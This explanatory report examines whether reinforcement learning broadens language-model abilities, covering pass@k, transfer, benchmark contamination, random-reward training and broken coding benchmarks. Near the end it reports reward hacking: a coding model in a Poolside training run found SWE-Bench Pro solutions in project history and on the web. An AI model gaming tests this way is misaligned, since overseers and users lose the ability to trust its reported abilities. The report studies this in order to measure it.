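Across the three trained models and three mathematics benchmarks, pass@1024 fell in seven of nine cases. It rose for all three models on BoxNet, a task that involves planning how to move coloured boxes to their targets. Gemma's BoxNet result is odd because its pass@1 fell even though its pass@1024 rose. It lost many successes on problems it could already solve and gained fewer on 14 problems it could not solve before.

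The AIME changes involve very few problems. Qwen's drop from 90% to 83.3% on AIME 2024 is a loss of two problems out of 30. Before RL, the model had solved one of them 3 times in 1,024 attempts and the other once. Its gain on AIME 2025 was also two problems, one of which it solved only once after RL. Chance could easily produce either change, because a model that fails all 1,024 attempts at a problem could still have a success rate of up to about 0.3%, at the 95% confidence level.

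Individual problems give better evidence. Gemma solved one BoxNet puzzle in none of 1,024 attempts before RL and in 749 afterwards. On one programming problem, Qwen went from 375 successes to none after RL on mathematics and code. Before that training, its programs had sometimes sorted the numbers first, which is fast, but every program it wrote afterwards exceeded the time limit. RL can therefore take a model from almost never solving a problem to usually solving it, and can also make a model stop solving a problem it sometimes solved before.

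### Choosing a strategy and carrying it out

Cheng and colleagues compared 16 of Qwen's answers from before RL with 16 from after it on each of 240 questions. A language model described the method behind each answer and grouped answers that used the same one. The average number of distinct methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, but 12.7% of the answers after RL used a method that none of the 16 earlier answers had used.

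The 12.7% can include routes that the base model could already take, because a route it takes 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 answers. A second batch of base answers would also contain some routes missing from the first. But some of the shifts are too large to be sampling noise. On one programming question, all 16 earlier answers compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the 16 later ones used binary search, a faster method.

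Cheng's team explains these results with the same two-step model that it used to derive the sigmoid. The chance of a correct answer depends on which strategy $z$ the language model picks and how well it carries that strategy out:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \sum_{z \text{ valid}} P(z)\,P(\text{correct} \mid z).$$

RL makes the strategies that worked in training more likely, and this preference spreads to other problems that look similar to the model. With enough training, the model keeps only the strategies $S$ that similar training problems support most, in their original proportions. If $M$ is the set of strategies that would solve a new problem, and $P_0$ gives the probabilities before RL, the chance of picking a valid one becomes

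$$P_{\text{RL}}(M) = \frac{P_0(S \cap M)}{P_0(S)}.$$

Suppose a model uses algebra 15% of the time, exhaustive search 5% of the time and guesswork 80% of the time. If training reinforces algebra and search equally, guesswork disappears and search rises to $5/20 = 25\%$. The model is then five times as likely to use the right strategy on a problem that only search can solve. If training reinforces only algebra, search falls to zero and the model can no longer solve that problem.

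In a model of RL training that assumes a fixed list of strategies, the range of solvable problems can widen or narrow without any new strategy appearing. Problems with a success rate of around one in a thousand affect pass@1024 most, because a small change in that rate determines whether they count as solved. Because the list is fixed, the model can't show whether RL ever creates strategies.

### Gains and losses outside mathematics

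By the same mechanism, training on mathematics should help some other tasks and hurt others, depending on the model's earlier habits. Cheng and colleagues tested Qwen and Gemma, trained on the same problems, on 14 benchmarks outside mathematics. Qwen improved on eight and got worse on six, while Gemma improved on four and got worse on ten.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Qwen before → after | Gemma before → after |
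|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 29.4 → 35.3 | 30.5 → 30.8 |
| ACPBench | Planning | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| ToolUse | Calling software tools | 30.9 → 22.7 | 43.3 → 52.6 |
| CoQA | Questions in a conversation about a text | 11.8 → 53.6 | 52.3 → 78.6 |
| IFEval | Following exact instructions | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |
| HaluEval | Spotting false answers | 35.8 → 29.1 | 61.2 → 60.2 |

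A lower score doesn't always mean a model has lost knowledge. In one ToolUse task, Qwen made the correct tool call before and after RL. But after RL, it then made up the tool's reply and called the tool again, so the grader marked the whole answer wrong.

Supervised fine-tuning lowered performance on outside benchmarks more than RL did. The team trained both models on 40,000 mathematics solutions written by a larger Qwen model. The smaller Qwen then scored 63.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 33.1% after RL in the same evaluation, but its scores fell on ten of the 14 outside benchmarks. Gemma's scores fell on all 14. In the strategy model, fine-tuning keeps only the strategies the teacher demonstrated, while RL keeps every strategy that works. Gemma may have declined more because its usual way of answering was less like the Qwen teacher's.

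### Whether a thousand attempts are a fair test

Pass@N can be badly misleading on GPQA Diamond. Each question has four options, so random guessing would get at least one correct answer in 16 attempts 99% of the time. In Cheng's tests, Qwen scored 91.1% with 16 attempts before RL and 84.5% after it, both lower than random guessing would score. The drop after RL may only mean that the model changes its answer less often.

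The problem is milder for questions with numerical answers. In *Beyond Pass@k*, Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) tested models on probability questions from *OMEGA* whose answers took only 30 different values. With 8,192 attempts at each question, the base model got every question right at least once, but so would random guessing among the 30 values.

One proposed alternative to pass@N is Cover@τ, the share of problems that a model solves in at least a fraction τ of its attempts. On harder versions of five *OMEGA* tasks, RL with GRPO raised the share of problems solved in at least a fifth of attempts from 14.9% to 22.7%, and the share solved in at least four-fifths from 1.1% to 12.0%. Pass@N is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all thresholds, and the weights favour low thresholds more as $N$ grows. At 1,024 attempts, the weighted average threshold is about 0.1%.

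Cover@τ is closer to what a user cares about, but it doesn't refute Yue and colleagues. They agree that RL makes models more reliable, and at high thresholds Cover@τ measures reliability.

Wen and colleagues address the objection more directly by counting an attempt only if both its answer and its reasoning are correct, using another model to check the reasoning. By this measure, a 32-billion-parameter model trained with RL beat its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024. They also prove that if correct reasoning leads to right answers more often than faulty reasoning does, rewarding only the answers still makes correct reasoning more likely on average. The comparison depends on how well the checking model judges reasoning. Guessing also can't explain the crossovers that Yue's team found in programming.

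Few users ask a model the same question a thousand times, and without an answer key they couldn't tell which answer was right. Many attempts are useful when a program can check them, as with software tests or formal proofs. For other work, pass@1024 is a better guide to what further training might bring out than to what the model can do for a user.

### Passing people under either view

Human baselines usually come from people who answer each question once, so the comparable score for a model is pass@1, its success rate on a single attempt. Suppose a base model has a 20% chance per attempt of solving each of 60% of a benchmark's problems, and never solves the rest. Its pass@1 is 12%. If RL raises each 20% to 95%, pass@1 rises to 57%, enough to beat a human score of 50%, but the model still can't solve any problem it couldn't solve before. A model that learned new skills could also reach 57%,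 so the score alone isn't enough to tell whether RL added new abilities.

If RL only sharpens existing abilities, pass@1 can never exceed the share of problems that the base model could already solve. In practice it seems to stall well below that limit. Cheng's Qwen model trained on mathematics and code scored 46.2% on AIME 2024 after 200 steps, and the sigmoid fitted to those steps had a ceiling of 46.6%. This was the run that began to level off when the team extended it. The base model had solved 90% of the problems at least once in 1,024 attempts. One reason for the gap may be that when a model solves a problem only once in a thousand attempts, a group of 16 attempts has a 1.6% chance of including a success, so RL rarely has a correct answer to reinforce.

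Such ceilings are rough estimates. On LiveCodeBench, the team fitted a ceiling of 48.5% to one model's scores when it measured compute in GPU-hours, but 38.0% to the same scores when it counted training steps.

The two views differ most on benchmarks where the base model almost never succeeds. If RL only sharpens existing skills, a developer has to wait for a better base model or train on a stronger model's solutions. If RL can also combine skills, the developer can train on easy combinations, as Yuan's team did, and expect some improvement on harder ones. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) gives similar advice and reports that practice on combined tasks also improves the individual skills. The choice of training tasks may then matter as much as the amount of RL compute in whether a model passes a human score.

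## Whether gains carry over to other tasks

Training on easy combinations of skills can help a model with harder combinations of the same skills. Developers also hope for transfer, meaning that training on some tasks improves a model on tasks unlike them. Without transfer, developers have to pay to train each ability separately, but if a month of RL on mathematics also makes a model better at law, the improvement in law costs nothing extra.

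### Four distances

A test can differ from the training tasks by a little or a lot.

| Distance from training | Example | Narrowest explanation for a gain |
|---|---|---|
| New questions from the same source | Train on old contest papers, test on this year's | The model has learned that contest's style and usual methods |
| A new version of the test | Train for ARC-AGI-2, test on ARC-AGI-3 | It has learned the tools and conventions that the versions share |
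| Another task in the field | Train on fixing bugs, test on writing new software | It knows more about programming |
| Another field | Train on mathematics, test on questions about a conversation | It has better general habits, such as checking its work or answering in the requested form |

A gain on one test doesn't show that the model will improve on tests less like its training tasks, because those tests remove something it may have relied on. Khatri's small-batch runs kept improving on new questions from the training pool after they had stopped improving on outside benchmarks. Models with similar scores on ARC-AGI-2 scored from 3% to 72% on ARC-AGI-3.

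Evidence of transfer depends on how much the test differs from the training data, which outsiders usually can't see. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6, for example, improved in several domains, but its RL tasks also came from several domains, so the gains may not be transfer. To measure transfer properly, researchers have to train the model in one field and test it in others.

### Mathematics training tested elsewhere

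Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, began by comparing more than 20 open models that were good at mathematics. In most of them, the gains in mathematics had not carried over to other domains. Models trained with RL did consistently better outside mathematics than models trained with supervised fine-tuning. But the models also differed in their training data and base models, so the comparison couldn't isolate the effect of the training method.

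The team therefore trained Qwen3-14B-Base both ways on the same mathematics questions. For fine-tuning, a larger Qwen model wrote solutions with its reasoning included, and the team kept those with correct final answers. For RL, the team used GRPO and rewarded correct answers.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Before | After fine-tuning | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Contest mathematics | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
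| OlympiadBench | Contest mathematics | 27.9 | 25.0 | 33.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench | Planning | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| HeadQA | Medical questions | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| CoQA | Questions in a conversation about a text | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| IFEval | Following exact instructions | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
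| HaluEval | Spotting false answers | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

RL raised the scores on all 12 benchmarks in the experiment. Fine-tuning lowered seven of them, including the score on OlympiadBench, a mathematics test, even though it quadrupled the AIME score and added 58 points in planning. A model can therefore improve in a field far from its training without improving on every test close to it.

Some of the losses may have little to do with ability. HaluEval's questions have yes-or-no answers, so guessing would get about half of them right. A score of 2.3% probably means the grader couldn't find a usable answer in most of the fine-tuned model's responses.

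The same problem can exaggerate gains. Huan and colleagues summarize transfer in an index, which divides the average relative gain in another group of tasks by the average relative gain in mathematics:

$$\text{TI} = 100 \times \frac{\text{mean of } (s_{\text{after}} - s_{\text{before}})/s_{\text{before}} \text{ in the other group}}{\text{mean of } (s_{\text{after}} - s_{\text{before}})/s_{\text{before}} \text{ in mathematics}}$$

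After RL, the index was 79.6 for the group covering science, programming, planning and medicine, and 29.3 for tasks that need little reasoning. A benchmark with a very low starting score dominates an index like this. ACPBench rose from 10.7% to 65.4%, a relative gain of more than 500%, while no other benchmark in its group gained as much as 40%. Without ACPBench, the group's index would be about 15 after RL and about zero after fine-tuning. RL still does better than fine-tuning, but the transfer looks much smaller.

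After RL on mathematics from the same base model, Cheng's team got almost the same ACPBench score as Huan's, but it had measured the base model's score as more than 40 points higher. Most of Huan's gain in planning therefore probably reflects how the base model presented its answers, or how the team asked for them. The gain in programming is more convincing, because both teams started from almost the same score and improved on it, Huan's by 11 points and Cheng's by 6. On IFEval and HaluEval, Huan's scores went up and Cheng's went down. Cheng's team also found that some effects changed direction with a different base model.

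Huan and colleagues think gains from RL transfer better than gains from fine-tuning because RL changes the model less. When they ran the same questions through the model before and after training, its token probabilities changed much less with RL. They also reduced the internal activity in each layer to two dimensions and measured how far the average moved. On mathematics, it moved 8.5 units after RL and 19.2 after fine-tuning. But on tasks that need little reasoning, the shifts were almost equal, at 36.9 and 38.2, even though RL raised the average score from 45.7% to 53.2% and fine-tuning cut it to 21.1%. The size of the shift therefore can't explain the gap in scores on these tasks, where the gap was largest.

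### SWE-2 and the Terminal-Bench gap

A commercial coding model shows how much results can change between two versions of the same test. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, released the model in September and described it in *Introducing SWE-2* (2026). The company started from Kimi K3, an open 2.8-trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and gave it further RL on coding tasks. The reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure, minus a penalty for the cost of the attempt.

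| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | DeepSWE 1.1 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Terminal-Bench 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 68.5% | 88.3% | 21.5% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 73.0% | 92.8% | 27.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 50.9% | 67.4% | 91.4% | 55.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 74.1% | 89.9% | 57.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 47.5% | 72.7% | 88.8% | 37.3% |
| Grok 4.6 | 48.0% | 67.5% | 88.4% | 20.3% |
| SWE-1.7 (Cognition's previous model) | 42.0% | 37.7% | 81.5% | 7.6% |

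Terminal-Bench gives a model tasks to carry out by typing commands. SWE-2 scored 1.4 points higher than Fable 5.1 on version 2.1 and 28.5 points lower on version 4. The 1.4-point lead is about one task out of 89 and could easily be chance. The 28.5-point deficit is about 19 tasks out of 66, well outside a 95% margin of roughly 16 points.

Kimi K3 was already 34.3 points behind Fable 5.1 on version 4 before Cognition trained it, so Cognition's RL didn't create this gap. The added RL brought it about 6 points closer. That RL added between 4.5 and 5.8 points on all four benchmarks, so its gains carried over to the newer test about as well as to the older one. The change of base model mattered more, since Kimi K3 scored 13.9 points higher on version 4 than SWE-1.7 did, even without Cognition's training. But Moonshot had already put Kimi K3 through extensive RL for coding, and that earlier RL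 could have contributed to the gap.

The two tests differ more than their version numbers suggest. Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding* lists version 2.1 as a repair of the 89 tasks released in November 2025. Version 3.0 replaced those with 74 new tasks in July 2026, and version 4.0 kept 66 of the new tasks in August. The new tasks cover science, security, hardware and media as well as software, so some of them test a model trained mainly on software engineering outside that field.

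Harder tasks explain part of the gap. Version 2.1 had become too easy to separate Kimi K3, Grok 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored within half a point of one another on it but between 20.3% and 37.3% on version 4. Terminal-Bench 4.0 also leaves out tasks that all the latest models solved five times out of five. If SWE-2 and Fable 5.1 would both have solved the eight missing tasks, removing them widened the gap between these two models by about 3 points.

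A difference in difficulty between versions 2.1 and 4 would not fully explain the scores. On version 4, the odds that Fable 5.1 solves a task (its successes divided by its failures) are about 3.4 times SWE-2's. If one ability determined every result and all tasks within a version were equally difficult, the ratio would be the same on version 2.1. SWE-2 scored 92.8% on that version, so Fable 5.1 would be expected to score about 97.7%. It scored 91.4%, a shortfall of five or six tasks. Some of these may be faulty tasks that no model can reliably pass, since the maintainers had to fix 28 of the 89 tasks for version 2.1.

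Overfitting is another possibility. Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, so Moonshot had months to train on tasks resembling the old ones but little or no time to do the same for the new ones. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open models optimize for benchmarks more aggressively than others do. But Grok 4.6, whose weights aren't public, has nearly the same pair of scores as Kimi K3. The leaders on the new test may also have benefited from training on similar tasks. When Terminal-Bench 3.0 launched, Fable 5 scored 33.8% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 34.4%. By September, Sol's score on version 4 was only about 3 points higher, while Fable 5.1 scored 22 points more than Fable 5 had. Anthropic may have improved the model generally or trained it on more tasks of this kind.

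The harness could matter too, as it did for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3. To produce the pattern here, a harness would have to lower the scores of Kimi K3 and SWE-2 on version 4 but not on 2.1. This could happen if the newer tasks ran long enough to overload the harness's memory, or if a slower model ran out of time. On Terminal-Bench-Science, another new set of tasks, drawn from scientists' own work, Kimi K3 solved 7.1% and Claude Opus 5 solved 30.0%. Both models ran in Anthropic's Claude Code, so a large gap appears even in the same harness, although Claude Code may suit Anthropic's models better.

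Weaker pretraining now looks like the least likely explanation. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, describes Moonshot's October model as a post-trained version of Kimi K3. Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* ranks the October model first. If the two models share their pretraining, better post-training was enough to take Kimi K3 from far behind to first place. But the new tasks had been out for three months when the October model was released, so Moonshot could have trained on similar ones.

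The most likely explanation is that Kimi K3's original training covered less of the work in the new tasks than Fable 5.1's did, and that version 2.1 was too easy and too narrow to show the difference. Checking this would require testing the models on tasks written after all of them had finished training.

### Scores that rise together

The main evidence for broad gains is that models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Epoch AI compared how 15 benchmarks rank models. The median rank correlation was 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics, and only slightly lower, at 0.68, for two in different categories. Some of this agreement comes from comparing models released years apart, because a model from 2026 beats one from 2023 at almost everything.

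Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis to look for a common factor behind the scores. This method finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models. That sum captured about half the variation, and every benchmark had a positive weight in it. Many models had scores for only some of the benchmarks, so Epoch AI filled in each missing score from the five most similar models, which may have made the common factor look stronger than it is.

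The next component was much smaller and only borderline significant. Models that scored high on it were good at working with tools and relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics, and the top five were all Claude models. Such differences persist, with GPT-6 Astra leading Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on Epoch AI's overall index but trailing it 164 to 167 on the software version (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*).

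Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce a common factor in benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it helps with everything. In the "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

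Suppose, for example, that each tenfold increase in RL on mathematics raises mathematics scores by 20 points but doesn't affect coding scores, and that RL on coding likewise raises only coding scores.

| Model | RL on mathematics | RL on coding | Mathematics score | Coding score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 unit | 1 unit | 40 | 30 |
| B | 10 units | 10 units | 60 | 50 |
| C | 100 units | 100 units | 80 | 70 |
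| D | 100 units | 1 unit | 80 | 30 |

The mathematics and coding scores of models A, B and C correlate perfectly because the developer expanded both kinds of training together, even though training on one doesn't improve the other. Only model D, which had more RL on mathematics but no more on coding, reveals this lack of transfer. Better pretraining could also produce a misleading correlation by raising both scores. Huan's experiment with a single 14-billion-parameter model is therefore more informative about transfer than a correlation across dozens of commercial models.

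Epoch AI treats the differences between Claude and other models as weak evidence for the contingent view, and developers' heavy spending on RL environments for particular industries as somewhat stronger evidence. The spending isn't conclusive, because a developer might buy legal tasks even if training on mathematics improved legal work, since practicing legal tasks directly helps more. If the contingent view is roughly right, capabilities can still improve across the board, but only while developers can afford each improvement.

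A good test would check whether the models with the highest general scores still do best on a task so unusual that no developer has trained for it. An obscure board game is a reasonable choice, though outsiders can't be sure that any task qualifies, because they don't know what is in the training data.

### Learning a board game by playing it

For its benchmark EBR-bench, Epoch AI chose *Earthborne Rangers*, a card-based game about exploring a wilderness, because models were unlikely to have memorized it and it needs little spatial reasoning. The benchmark covers the first five days of the game's campaign, which take an experienced player two to four hours. A player can complete up to 21 objectives and has to discover what they are.

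According to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, a model plays ten games, the first eight for practice, and its score is the better of the last two. Its weights stay fixed throughout, so it can improve only by using what it has written down. When the record of play grows too long, software condenses it into a summary, and only the model's notes reliably preserve the details.

Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reported in July that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not improve over as many as 30 games and stayed far below an expert's 20 objectives. Newer models scored slightly higher than those of a year earlier, but only because they started higher. The models rarely tried different decks, although the choice of deck could roughly double the best possible score. They also took 2.1 points of fatigue, the game's equivalent of damage,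 per round, compared with 0.6 for an expert and 3.5 for random play. A guide containing one experienced player's advice added only 2 to 3.5 objectives, though a more detailed guide later helped more. Epoch AI concluded that models were still fairly limited by what their training had covered.

That result lasted only a few months. Epoch AI's author page *Benjamin Ou* notes that GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score in more than half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card that let it skip much of the game's difficulty. The best human player had used the same card. Epoch AI has since banned the card, because finding one trick is weaker evidence of learning than getting better at the whole game. Frontier models now score above the median person on average and occasionally match the best.

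For the human comparison, Epoch AI recruited 15 people from its researchers' personal and professional networks. They earned $30 an hour for up to 60 hours, plus a bonus of 25% for reaching 10 objectives or 50% for reaching 15. Like the models, they had up to ten games, and they used nearly the same text interface. Two dropped out. Thirteen acquaintances with mixed experience of the game make a rough baseline, but few benchmarks give people this much time to practise.

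A high final score could reflect skill the model already had, so Epoch AI measures learning separately. It compares a model's score after ten games with its score in a separate run of two games, where the model knows from the start that both count. If the model completes 12 objectives after practice and 7 without it, its learning score is 5. For people, who can't start afresh, Epoch AI subtracts the better of the first two games from the better of the last two.

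Models' learning scores were zero or negative in July. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 showed a gain of 5 objectives in one experimental setting, and other frontier models showed gains of 2 to 3. Ou names Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 as the first models to improve substantially over ten games in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*. People may have tried less hard in their first games because those games didn't count, which would exaggerate how much they learned. Epoch AI found no sign of this in the records of play, but if it did happen, the models are closer to people in how much they learn than the comparison suggests.

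The learning score gives evidence about transfer that a single score can't. If a developer had secretly trained a model on similar games, the model would probably do well in the two-game run too, so subtracting that run would remove much of the advantage. The remainder is improvement from playing the game itself. A model that can improve this way needs less transfer from training, because it can learn part of a new task while doing it.

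A low learning score may only mean that a model started strong, since one that already completes 19 objectives in its first games can gain at most 2. In an outside audit, Generality Labs also argued that the setup limits models' performance, for instance because they let their notes fill up with anecdotes and contradictions. Epoch AI decided not to force models to clean up their notes because it considers keeping good notes part of the ability being measured.

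It isn't known why the newer models are better at learning from practice. RL on long tasks may have taught them to keep useful notes and revise a failing plan, which would mean that skills from those tasks transferred to a game they hadn't trained on. Better pretraining or longer reasoning could also explain the improvement. To find out, a developer would have to run EBR-bench on one model before and after RL on other long tasks.

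## How a score can rise without the ability

EBR-bench separates what a model learned from what it could already do, but most benchmarks give only a final score. That score can rise without a gain in ability if the test questions leaked into the training data, the grader is faulty, or the model finds a way to pass without doing the task. RL can make all of these problems worse because it reinforces whatever earns a reward.

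### Leaked questions

Contamination usually enters through pretraining. Developers train on huge amounts of web text, including GitHub projects that store benchmark problems next to their solutions. Keeping test questions out of RL, as DeepSeek did with the 2024 AIME, doesn't remove copies already in the pretraining text.

One way to detect a leak is to show a model part of a question and see whether it can finish it. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, tried this on MATH-500, a widely used set of 500 mathematics problems. Given the first 60% of each problem, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time and gave the right answer 53.6% of the time. Llama-3.1-8B completed 3.8% of the problems and answered 2.4% correctly. On a newer test, LiveMathBench, the Qwen model completed none of the questions and answered 2% correctly.

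This check can miss a leak, since a model may have learned from a paraphrase or a worked solution without being able to recite the question. It can also raise false alarms if it shows the model too much of the question, because some endings are easy to guess. Given the first 80% of each AIME 2025 problem, the Qwen model reproduced the rest exactly for 16.7% of the problems and Llama did so for 10%, although both models are older than the exam.

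### Training on random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the same Qwen model with GRPO for 300 steps under different reward rules. (This is Rulin Shao, not the Shao of *DeepSeekMath*.) In one version, a coin toss decided whether each attempt got a reward of 1 or 0. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training.

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 | Gain on AIME 2024 |
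|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 points | 15.3 points |
| The answer the untrained model gave most often | 27.1 points | – |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 points | 10.2 points |
| A coin toss | 21.4 points | 10.2 points |
| Any answer in the requested format | 13.8 points | 10.3 points |

Rewards given at random raised MATH-500 scores almost three-quarters as much as rewards for correct answers did. Changing the chance of a reward to 0.1%, 30% or 70% led to similar improvements at different speeds.

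The team then tried eight more models. Two general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved clearly with all the non-random rewards, even the reward for wrong answers. The scores of four Llama 3 models and two versions of OLMo2-7B mostly stayed flat or fell when the reward had little to do with correctness. The OLMo models improved substantially only with rewards for correct answers.

The gains were also smaller on newer questions. On AIME 2025, rewarding the Qwen model for something other than correct answers changed its score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. The largest gain is little more than one question out of 30.

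### Why random rewards helped

A coin toss carries no information about which answers are right, so the improvement must come from something the model already had, though researchers disagree about what that was.

Shao and colleagues think random rewards reinforced something useful that the Qwen model already did often, which was to write Python code as part of its reasoning, though it couldn't run the code. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without it, and training raised the share of answers with code from 65% to over 90%.

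They trace this to clipping, the limit on how far one update can shift a token's probability. Suppose the limit is 20% in either direction. A token with a probability of 0.9 can rise by at most 11%, to 1, so the upper limit never restrains it, but the lower limit of 0.72 can. For a token with a probability of 0.05, the limits are 0.06 and 0.04, and both can apply. Over many random updates, this asymmetry favours whatever the model already does most.

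The switch to code can explain only part of the gain. If every answer had used code and answers with code had stayed 60.9% accurate, the score would have risen by 11.5 points, about half of the actual 21.4-point gain.

Wu and colleagues argue instead that random rewards helped the model retrieve leaked answers. They repeated the training on new arithmetic problems generated by a program. Correct rewards steadily improved the Qwen model, random rewards gave no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly made it worse. They conclude that the model's mathematical strength doesn't explain the earlier gains from random rewards. That seems too strong, since long arithmetic may offer fewer good habits to bring out than varied contest problems do.

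They also found that part of the apparent gain came from a low starting score. The Qwen base model does much worse when its prompt uses the official chat format, and RL mostly brought its score back to the level it reached without that format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make a similar criticism of many reported RL gains. They think a trained model should at least outscore the untrained model with a better prompt.

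Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, propose a third explanation that doesn't depend on leaks. They found that clipping under random rewards makes a model's output more predictable, but that predictability alone doesn't improve it. They also believe their training data was clean, because none of it appears in Qwen's listed sources. Even if it was, the test questions could still have leaked. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, reports evidence that the clipping effect is too small to teach anything and that gains also appear outside the Qwen family. It leaves the question open because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings.

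Later experiments suggest that the prompt matters too. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), researchers gave an OLMo-2 model random rewards for responding to strings of random tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether the string came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The instruction may bring out useful behaviour that some of the random updates then strengthen.

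There is good evidence that MATH-500 leaked into Qwen's training data, but the leak probably doesn't fully explain why training with random rewards raised scores. Whatever the cause, the gains are large enough that a 20-point rise by a Qwen2.5 model on an old mathematics test is poor evidence that the model learned anything from the reward.

### How SWE-bench Verified lost its standing

A faulty grader can raise or lower a score. If a coding test is too loose, it accepts incomplete fixes, and RL reinforces them. METR (2026) found that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the fixes that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. A test that is too strict gives a correct fix the same zero as a wrong one, so training makes the correct approach less likely.

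OpenAI helped create SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 to remove such faults from the original SWE-bench. Three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and 500 went into the new set. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the slow progress was due to the models or the test.

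It audited the 138 problems that its o3 model hadn't consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems:

- In 35.5%, the tests demanded particular details of the code that a correct fix didn't need. One set of tests imported a function by a name that the problem description never mentioned.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. One description covered a single bug, but the tests came from a change that had fixed three.
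- The other 5.1% had various other faults.

The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI audited and amounts to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the 500. If nobody could solve those 82 honestly, the highest honest score would be 83.6%, only 2.7 points above the 80.9% that models had reached.

Leaks make strict tests even more misleading, because a model that remembers the original fix also knows the unstated details. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which added 6.2 points to its score. On one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't clearly ask for, and GPT-5.2 mentioned in its reasoning the software version that had introduced it. OpenAI also had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark for up to 15 turns per problem. Each model could recite the original fix or exact details of the description for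 some problems.

The benchmark's maintainers don't seem to have answered the audit directly. SWE-bench's website still presents the set as suitable for "reliable evaluation". In a June post, Ofir Press (2026), one of SWE-bench's creators, rejected the general objection that public data invalidates such tests. Press argued that models score close to 0% on them at first, so they can't have memorized the answers. This is a good argument about models that exist when a test comes out, but it's less convincing for models trained years later, after the test and its solutions have spread across the web.

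### The replacement had the same problem

OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer tasks and 731 public problems. *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) had described it as resistant to contamination, and the best models solved 23% of it at the time. Eight months later the best score was 80.3%.

OpenAI then audited this benchmark too and stopped recommending it. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Agents supervised by researchers identified 200 broken tasks, and human engineers identified 249. If that estimate is right, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed broken tasks that make up at least a tenth of the benchmark, whether through loose tests, lucky guesses or prior knowledge of the answers.

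*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes the repair, in which the team fixed 391 tasks and dropped 89, leaving 642. Whenever engineers rewrote an instruction that an audit had flagged, a colleague who hadn't seen the original had to solve the task from the new text alone. The team also improved the grading software for every task.

On the repaired version, Claude Opus 5 scores 99.4% and the weakest model tested, Claude Haiku 5.5, scores 87.2%. The earlier scores came from other models and included the 89 dropped tasks, so the rise to 99.4% doesn't measure the effect of the repair. But the high score does suggest that many of the failures on the old version came from flaws in the benchmark. It also makes the best models hard to compare, so the team added a set of 51 hard tasks, on which scores range from 52.9% to 98.0%.

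### Looking up the answer

Reward hacking becomes possible when there is an easier way to pass in an environment than doing the task. Benchmarks made from old bug fixes are especially vulnerable because the answers are already public. An agent can sometimes find the fix on the web or in a copy of the project's later history.

RL reinforces such shortcuts whenever they earn a reward. In *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, Adams, Patankar and Martin describe a training run at Poolside, a developer of coding models. Over one weekend, the model's score on SWE-Bench Pro jumped by 20% to about 64%, which put it at the top of the leaderboard, above much larger models. The team became suspicious because the model's scores on other benchmarks hadn't jumped, though a slower rise might not have attracted attention. The model had been finding the solutions in the project history. After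 removing that history, the team found agents looking for solutions on GitHub and elsewhere on the web.

The environment builders Barber and Denain interviewed ranked reward hacking among their top concerns, and the developers of *MiMo-V2.6* built several layers of defence against it.

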